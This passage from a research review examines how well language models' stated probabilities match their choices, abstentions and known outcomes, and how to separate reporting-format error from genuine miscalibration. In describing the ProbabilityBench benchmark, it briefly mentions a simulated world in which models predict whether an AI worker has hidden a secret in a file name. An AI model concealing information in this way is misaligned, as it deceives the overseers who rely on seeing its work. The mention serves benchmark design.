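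Compression would appear in these estimates. If a model reported 14% whenever it judged the probability to be 5%, it would start accepting a bet with a 5% threshold only when its stated probability reached about 14%. Of three models chosen to represent different levels of ability, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had switching points closest to the instructed thresholds. This is evidence against a large distortion that affects its reports but not its choices.

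In weaker models, the switching point depended on how the choice was described, and was often higher when it was described as a bet. A distorted report would shift the switching point equally in all three descriptions, so the difference must come from how the models made the choice. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the difference.

The descriptions were similar enough for Smolin and Wilder to fit a rule to two of them and predict choices in the third, much as Snowberg and Wolfers used win bets to predict exacta prices. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60–80% of the variation in choices, even in a subject area not used to fit the rule. However, a model may choose by working out the number it would report and comparing it with the threshold in the prompt. The choice would then agree with the reported number even if that number were distorted.

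Bets on real forecasting questions gave less favourable results. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for probabilities on 366 Metaculus questions, then gave each model $100 to bet at the platform's current odds. Some prompts told the model to maximise its average winnings, which means betting everything on the underpriced side. Others told it to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. To do that, a model whose probability b for "yes" is higher than the price m should stake (b − m)/(1 − m) of its money. With a probability of 55.4% and a price of 45.4%, it should bet about $18.30.

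No model bet on the side favoured by its own probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs in most cases. Most of the models understood the task. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed perfect bets on a fair coin at skewed odds, even though one of the worked examples in that prompt lists a stake of $13.30 where the formula gives $40.

The mismatch could arise because the model changed its judgment between the prompts. Unlike the probability question, the betting prompt showed a price, asked for a new estimate and allowed reasoning. Moving toward the price would not by itself reverse a bet, since a model that starts at 30% and moves halfway to a price of 45% should still bet on "no". Random variation could reverse close decisions, but it would not push the match rate below 50%.

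Something more systematic must have affected the GPT models' bets, possibly the worked example in the betting prompt, in which someone whose belief is ten points above the price bets on "yes". If models copied that bet while their own probabilities were mostly below the price, many bets would contradict their stated beliefs. This is speculative, but it fits the finding that models chose the same side under the two instructions about 85–90% of the time. The experiment shows that the probability a model states under one prompt can be a poor predictor of its bets under another, but it doesn't show which of them reflects the model's judgment.

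### Whether a model can have a stake

Money gives people a reason to bet according to their beliefs. A chat model keeps no winnings, so a payoff in a prompt is an instruction to act as if the payoff mattered. Yamin and colleagues avoided assuming particular preferences partly because it is hard to give a model a credible incentive.

They did test a milder incentive by telling models they would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the new probabilities typically differed from the old ones by 7 to 11 points, about as much as repeated answers to the original prompt varied. Llama's differed by 22 points, more than twice its usual variation. Mentioning a score had no clear effect on three of the four models. Using a scoring rule as a training reward is different because training changes the model itself.

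Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had models bet a fictional currency on their predictions. Three models predicted whether each of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 maths and logic questions. In one condition they only made predictions, and in the other they also staked between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction at even odds, from a starting balance of 1,000,000. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions in total, and the models received the results after each of the four rounds.

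| Stake | Predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Betting did not clearly make the models more accurate. Accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.089). Over the four rounds, accuracy improved significantly more with stakes (12.0 points) than without (2.9 points), but it also started about four points lower with stakes.

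Larger stakes went with more accurate predictions, but part of this relationship comes from the budget. Total stakes in a round could not exceed the model's balance, which limited the average stake to about 6,700 coins in the first round. By the fourth round, a larger average balance had raised that limit to about 29,000. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same period, so large stakes were more common when predictions were better anyway. The pilot also did not include stated probabilities, so it cannot show whether stakes measure confidence better.

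A stake is even harder to convert into a probability. At even odds, the strategy with the highest average winnings is to stake the maximum on the surest predictions and the minimum on the rest, while a more cautious strategy spreads the money. In the first round of one run, Qwen 3 Max staked a single coin on every prediction and got 70% of them right. Researchers who read those stakes as confidence would have concluded that the model was guessing. A stake is also a number the model has to write, so the preference for round numbers can affect it too.

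Simple choices avoid some of these problems. A researcher could let a model choose between 100 points if an event happens and a lottery with a 5% chance of 100 points. A model that judges the event 3% likely should choose the lottery, and one that judges it 10% likely should choose the event. Because the prize is the same and neither option can lose points, the model's attitude to risk should not affect its choice. Repeating the offer with different lottery odds would narrow down the model's estimate without asking it to write a number, though the odds in the prompt could still influence that estimate.

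### Committing to an answer or abstaining

Models can also make choices without invented money. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence in a separate step. Later, each model decided whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence prompt did not mention this decision. The experiment covered four models without reasoning and four with it, with Qwen3-235B in both groups.

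Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted abstention with how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for abstention than for correctness. Recalibrated token probabilities had about the same AUROC for both. An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), found that stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict abstention after accounting for the other.

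A gap of this size is not enough to show that the confidence ratings are poor probabilities, because a perfectly calibrated model can produce one. Suppose a model is right on 80% of one half of its answers and 40% of the other half, and states those numbers as its confidence. It commits to the first group and abstains on the second. Its confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, a gap of 0.29, because some answers in the first group are wrong and some in the second are right.

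Kumaran recognised this problem and removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. For the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concluded that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

An ordinary misjudgment could produce the same result. If a model overrates an answer because it sounds familiar, it will state high confidence and answer rather than abstain, so the error will predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither the decision nor correctness. This holds if the noise affects only the written rating. But in the explanation Kumaran set out to exclude, the model abstains when its confidence,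 including the noise, falls below a threshold, so the noise would predict abstention too.

Evidence from the models' activations supports a common cause but does not identify it. In Gemma 4, a probe of the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Kumaran then isolated an activation direction linked to stated confidence but not to token probabilities. Shifting the activations along this direction toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. The direction could represent a readiness to commit to an answer or a mistaken estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

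In either case, high stated confidence is better evidence that a model won't abstain than that its answer is correct. Using it as a probability still requires checking it against outcomes. The experiment cannot show whether a stated 90% should be 70%, because AUROC depends only on how confidence values are ranked and the abstention prompt set no payoffs. The standard prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions had no correct option. A neutral prompt led to fewer abstentions, but the gap remained.

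Other results limit this conclusion. In the models without reasoning, token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, but in reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven available comparisons. When Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers, the rank correlation between token-based confidence and keeping the answer also varied by model, from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini.

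One of Kumaran's results is a clear example of an elicitation artifact. On the difficult multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a numerical confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, yet it abstained more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Its decisions to abstain therefore contained information about its correctness that was missing from the numbers. When it rated its confidence using ten labelled categories instead, its ratings helped predict whether it would abstain.

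Agreement between confidence and choice is harder to interpret, because the same artifact can affect both. Both of Kumaran's prompts showed the model its own answer, and models tend to rate a claim higher when it appears in the prompt. This could have raised both the model's stated confidence and how often it committed to that answer. A choice between the answer and a lottery would have the same problem, since the answer would still appear in the prompt. Researchers could test for this artifact by offering the lottery choice for each of several competing answers and checking whether the implied probabilities add up to more than 100%.

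## Estimating how much of the error comes from elicitation

A model's choices can reveal that its stated probability leaves something out, but they rarely show how many points of error each stage adds. Researchers can measure this most directly on tasks where they know the correct probability. For real forecasts, they have to ask the same questions in many formats and see how much of the error changes with the format.

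### Coins, marbles and life tables

Games of chance have the simplest correct probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to perform ten random actions, such as flipping a coin or picking a card, and compared the token probability of each reply with the theoretical probability. The table shows results for four of the prompts that explicitly asked for a fair or random result, averaged over five replies.

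| Action | Theoretical probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Roll a die | 16.7% | 92.4% | 59.3% |
| Pick a card | 1.9% | 13% | 99.4% |
| Pick a bingo ball | 1.3% | 4% | 70% |

Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time, yet in conversation they described the correct distributions. Reading the token probability of "heads" as a forecast would therefore produce a 50-point error, all of it caused by the readout.

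*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which models completed sentences about drawing a marble from a bag. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a token probability of 99.7%. GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour named first in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B often favoured the one named second. The order of the colours in the prompt doesn't change what is in the bag, so the part of the error that depends on order is an artifact.

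The output format matters on such tasks too. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) tested the decision model Jev on the same items with known probabilities in three output formats, ten times each. Average overlap with the correct distribution, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.918 in one format and 0.886 in another. Jev was less well calibrated in the third, where it chooses among options. The items were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference.

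LifeEval, the test in which models guess a person's age at death, has less obvious answers. Michael and colleagues calculate the chance that a guess of k is within r years of the truth as

P = Σ S(i) × q(i), for each age i from k − r to k + r

where S(i) is the chance of surviving to age i, and q(i) is the death rate at that age in US Social Security tables. Suppose a person has reached 90, and the death rates at 90, 91 and 92 are 15%, 17% and 19% (round numbers for illustration). A guess of 91 with a margin of one year then has a probability of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.19, or 43%.

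This calculation scores the guesses the model actually made, so it distinguishes bad guesses from misplaced confidence in good ones. The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time.

| Model | Success rate of guesses | Average stated probability | ECE | Multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 90% |
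| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 100% |

The guesses were about equally good, so almost all of the difference in ECE comes from the probabilities. Rounding is not the main cause, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash but was better calibrated. Rounding also explains at most 2.5 of the roughly 25 points by which the models overestimated their chances of being right with a margin of one year.

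LifeEval does not show where the other 22 points come from. A model may recall the wrong death rates, add them up incorrectly, or write a number that doesn't match its sum.

### When the working and the answer disagree

Problems that state all the rates can separate these errors. Suppose one part in 1,000 is faulty, and an alarm sounds for 80% of faulty parts and 20% of good ones. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault is

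(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.2) = 0.4%

If the model's written reasoning arrives at 0.4% but its final answer is 1%, the error is in how the model reported its estimate. This may happen because the scale has no smaller value or because the model avoids decimals. If the reasoning also arrives at 1%, the error is in the calculation, and a finer scale won't help. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so researchers should also repeat the problem on a finer scale and check whether the answer changes from 1% to 0.4%.

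Where no true rates exist, researchers can check whether a model's final probability is consistent with its other estimates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) collected two models' probabilities before and after new evidence, along with their estimates of how strong the evidence was. The final probabilities were consistently lower than the models' initial probabilities and evidence estimates implied. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026), a regression of reported log-probabilities on the inputs to Bayes' rule had a slope of 1.16, where the rule requires 1. When the numbers don't match, at least one must be wrong, but researchers can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

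### Why these results may not carry over to forecasts

A question such as whether a government will fall doesn't come with a list of rates to combine. Without a calculated number to copy, a model may rely more on default answers, so the error in its reports could be larger than on textbook problems.

A gap between a model's calculation and its reported answer is also harder to interpret when the calculation is incomplete. In AIA Forecaster's swimming example, the model calculated 0.6% and reported 3%, and part of that increase was a sensible allowance for factors the calculation left out. In the alarm problem, the calculation leaves nothing out, so any increase is an error. Familiarity may matter as well, because models have probably seen many coin and dice problems in training, and Michael and colleagues note that models may have seen the life tables too.

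*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to forecasting while keeping exact probabilities. It has three simulated worlds, in which models predict whether a journal will accept a paper, a company will default, or an AI worker has hidden a secret in a file name. A short memo describes each case but leaves out some of the factors that decide the outcome. Summing over all possible values of those factors gives the exact probability, such as 12.3% for one company's default. The models never see the underlying rates and have to infer them from example memos with known outcomes.

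Because the exact probability is available for every memo, the benchmark can score each report without waiting for an outcome. It uses KL divergence, the part of the logarithmic penalty that a perfect forecaster would avoid. Reporting 10% for an event with a 2% chance gives a KL divergence of 0.051 in natural-log units.

More evidence sometimes increased the error. On paper acceptance, raising the number of examples from zero to 50 lowered Jev's average divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the examples, or the longer prompt may have changed how it reported its estimate. The exact probabilities measure the error but don't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what a good reasoner with only those examples would have concluded.

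### Asking the same questions in every format

For real forecasts, researchers can vary the format and hold the questions fixed. A full design would cross four factors: the response scale, the prompt wording, the list of outcomes, and the readout (for example, a stated probability or a series of choices). Two versions of each factor make 16 formats. Asking 1,000 questions five times in each format requires 80,000 answers, or more if a readout takes several choices.

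Repeating a single format doesn't show how much the answers depend on that format. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked models whether one business model was better than another, using a yes-or-no question, a five-point scale and a probability from 0 to 100, with 20 runs each. GPT-4o mini almost always answered "no" to the yes-or-no question but leaned toward "yes" on the other two. A researcher who ran only the yes-or-no question would have seen consistent answers and no sign that the format affected them.

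*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings of written English to show how to divide a limited budget. It reports a dependability coefficient, the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between texts. The coefficient was 0.67 for one run of one prompt, 0.71 for five runs of that prompt, and 0.78 for one run of each of four prompts.

The best allocation depends on the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in one set of safety ratings, the choice of rating model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. It therefore recommends a small pilot study before the main experiment.

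With the answers and outcomes collected, the next step is to fit one equation for each format:

logit P(event) = α + β × logit(report)

This is the Platt scaling equation, where logit means log-odds, but here it measures the error instead of correcting it. Calibrated reports give an α of 0 and a β of 1, and compressed reports give a β above 1.

Differences in α and β between formats measure the effect of the format. If all the formats share a departure from α = 0 and β = 1, that departure may be genuine miscalibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* fits a similar model to people's judgments, with an intercept and slope that vary between experimental conditions. For a language model, the formats would replace the conditions.

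Three details affect the estimates:

- Noise in the reports lowers β, so researchers should average the log-odds over several runs before fitting the equation.
- α describes events reported at 50%, so on its own it says little about rare ones. It is clearer to compare the frequencies that the fitted lines predict for a small report. With α at 0 and β at 1.2, for example, events reported at 2% should happen 0.9% of the time.
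- A straight line may not fit the whole scale. Sarfati and colleagues found that their forecasting model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50%, but answers rated 93% were right only 70% of the time. A line fitted to all of those reports could suggest correcting low probabilities that were already accurate.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 2,000 questions in four formats, which combine two response scales with two ways of listing the outcomes. The questions form two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 30 of the events happen (3%), and in the second, 800 happen (80%). To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives the same report for every question in a group.

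| Format | Report for the 3% group | Report for the 80% group | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten, yes or no | 10% | 70% | 0.03 | 1.60 |
| Multiples of ten, full list of outcomes | 10% | 80% | −0.49 | 1.36 |
| Decimals allowed, yes or no | 7% | 74% | −0.01 | 1.34 |
| Decimals allowed, full list of outcomes | 5% | 76% | 0.02 | 1.19 |

All four slopes are above 1, so the estimates are compressed in every format, but the amount varies widely. Estimates for the unlikely events are 7 points too high in the first format and 2 points too high in the last. Switching from the first format to the last removes 5 of the 7 points, or 71% of the error.

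How those 5 points divide between the scale and the list depends on which changes first. If the scale changes first, the report falls from 10% to 7%, and the full list then lowers it to 5%, so the scale accounts for 3 points and the list for 2. If the list changes first, the report stays at 10%, because this model never writes 0% and the coarse scale has no other value below 10%. The scale then accounts for all 5 points. Averaging over the two orders gives 4 points to the scale and 1 to the list. This is a reasonable convention, but the data don't show that it is better than the others.

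The 71% also depends on the unit. In log-odds, the error for unlikely events falls from 1.28 to 0.53, or 58%. The squared error, which the Brier score uses, falls by 92%. A study that reports only one of these percentages could make the format look much more or less important. The starting point matters too, since someone who began with decimals and a yes-or-no question would remove only 2 of 4 points.

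The drop from 10% to 5% is a difference between the model's reports, so researchers can measure it without knowing any outcomes. The remaining 2 points of error also depend on how many events happened, which is subject to chance. Because 30 of the 1,000 events happened, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 2.1% to 4.3%. The remaining error could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.9 points, and the share of the total error removed by the format could be anywhere from 63% to 87%.

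Choosing the best of many formats after seeing the results would make the remaining error look smaller than it is. To avoid this, researchers can choose the format on half of the questions and measure the error on the other half. They can then test the remaining 2 points of error by having the model choose between a bet on the event and a lottery.

### What the regression cannot separate

Formats may share a bias, and the regression would count it as a candidate for genuine miscalibration. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings by making every combination of prompt and model favour longer texts. The averaged ratings had high reliability and agreed well with the human ones, and Kishore found the bias only by looking for an effect of length. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports what may be a real example of a shared bias. Models assigned higher probabilities than people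 do to expressions such as "unlikely", and neither changing the scale nor asking for an explanation reliably corrected this.

Format effects can also differ between subjects. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compared 40 pairs of rating scales for scoring texts and found that the effect of changing the scale depended much more on the task than on the prompting strategy. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), pooling prediction-market data across subjects can hide large differences in calibration. A single α and β for politics, sport and economics might therefore not describe any of them well.

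A new format may change the model's judgment as well as its report. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared direct questions with prompts that asked for the forecast as a story. With the story prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Writing a story may have changed the models' conclusions, so the difference may not be purely a reporting error. Messing advises treating changes in output format or reasoning as separate factors, because they can alter what the test measures.

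Reports of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the regression cannot use them as they are. The small number that researchers substitute for 0% can determine the result. If the last format in the example had given 0% to all the unlikely events, replacing 0% with 1% would produce a β of 0.85, and replacing it with 0.1% would produce 0.60.

Dropping reports of 0% is no better. Jhang found that some formats produce far fewer of them than others, so this would remove different questions from each format. It is safer to treat 0% as a range, such as 0% to 0.5% on a whole-number scale, and to show how often the events given 0% happened.

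### How many rare events a test needs

Measuring the error that remains requires many outcomes. If a model reports p₀ and the events really happen at rate p₁, the number of independent questions needed to detect the difference is about

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

This assumes the conventional error rates, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

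| Reported | Actual | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 110 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 |
| 2% | 1% | 1,280 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 13,000 |

Distinguishing a 1% event rate from a 2% one therefore takes roughly 1,000 questions to which the model assigns the same low probability. If only a tenth of its forecasts are that low, the full set needs about 10,000 questions. Questions that depend on the same result provide less information than independent ones.

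Estimating a whole calibration curve takes even more questions. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, review rules of thumb from medicine that require at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate a calibration slope, and at least 200 of each to estimate a curve. If 1% of the events asked about happen, that means at least 10,000 questions for a slope and 20,000 for a curve. Riley and colleagues consider these rules too crude, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed, and recommend calculating the sample size for each study. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give formulas for estimating a slope precisely and for detecting a departure from a target value.

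Small samples can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated medical model, with 100 patients each. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated frequency of the outcome ranged from about 0% to 30% across studies. *ProbabilityBench* found that a measure of calibration error across subgroups was above zero even for the exact probabilities. Researchers should therefore compare a model's measured error with the error a perfect forecaster would show on the same number of questions.

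Most forecasting tests are too small for this purpose. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes earlier studies with 31 and 300 questions. The benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had 1,367 resolved events in total, but distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about that many at a single forecast value. Simulated worlds like those of Lee and colleagues avoid this shortage, though results from simulated disasters may not apply to elections or wars.

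No published study appears to have carried out the whole decomposition for rare events. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) crossed many prompts with several models on the same 100 forecasting questions, but it analysed accuracy and did not fit a calibration line for each prompt. Jhang crossed wording with response format, but for situations with no known probabilities. Kim and Kang changed the scoring context, but for factual answers rather than forecasts. A crossed experiment on Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds could supply the estimate.
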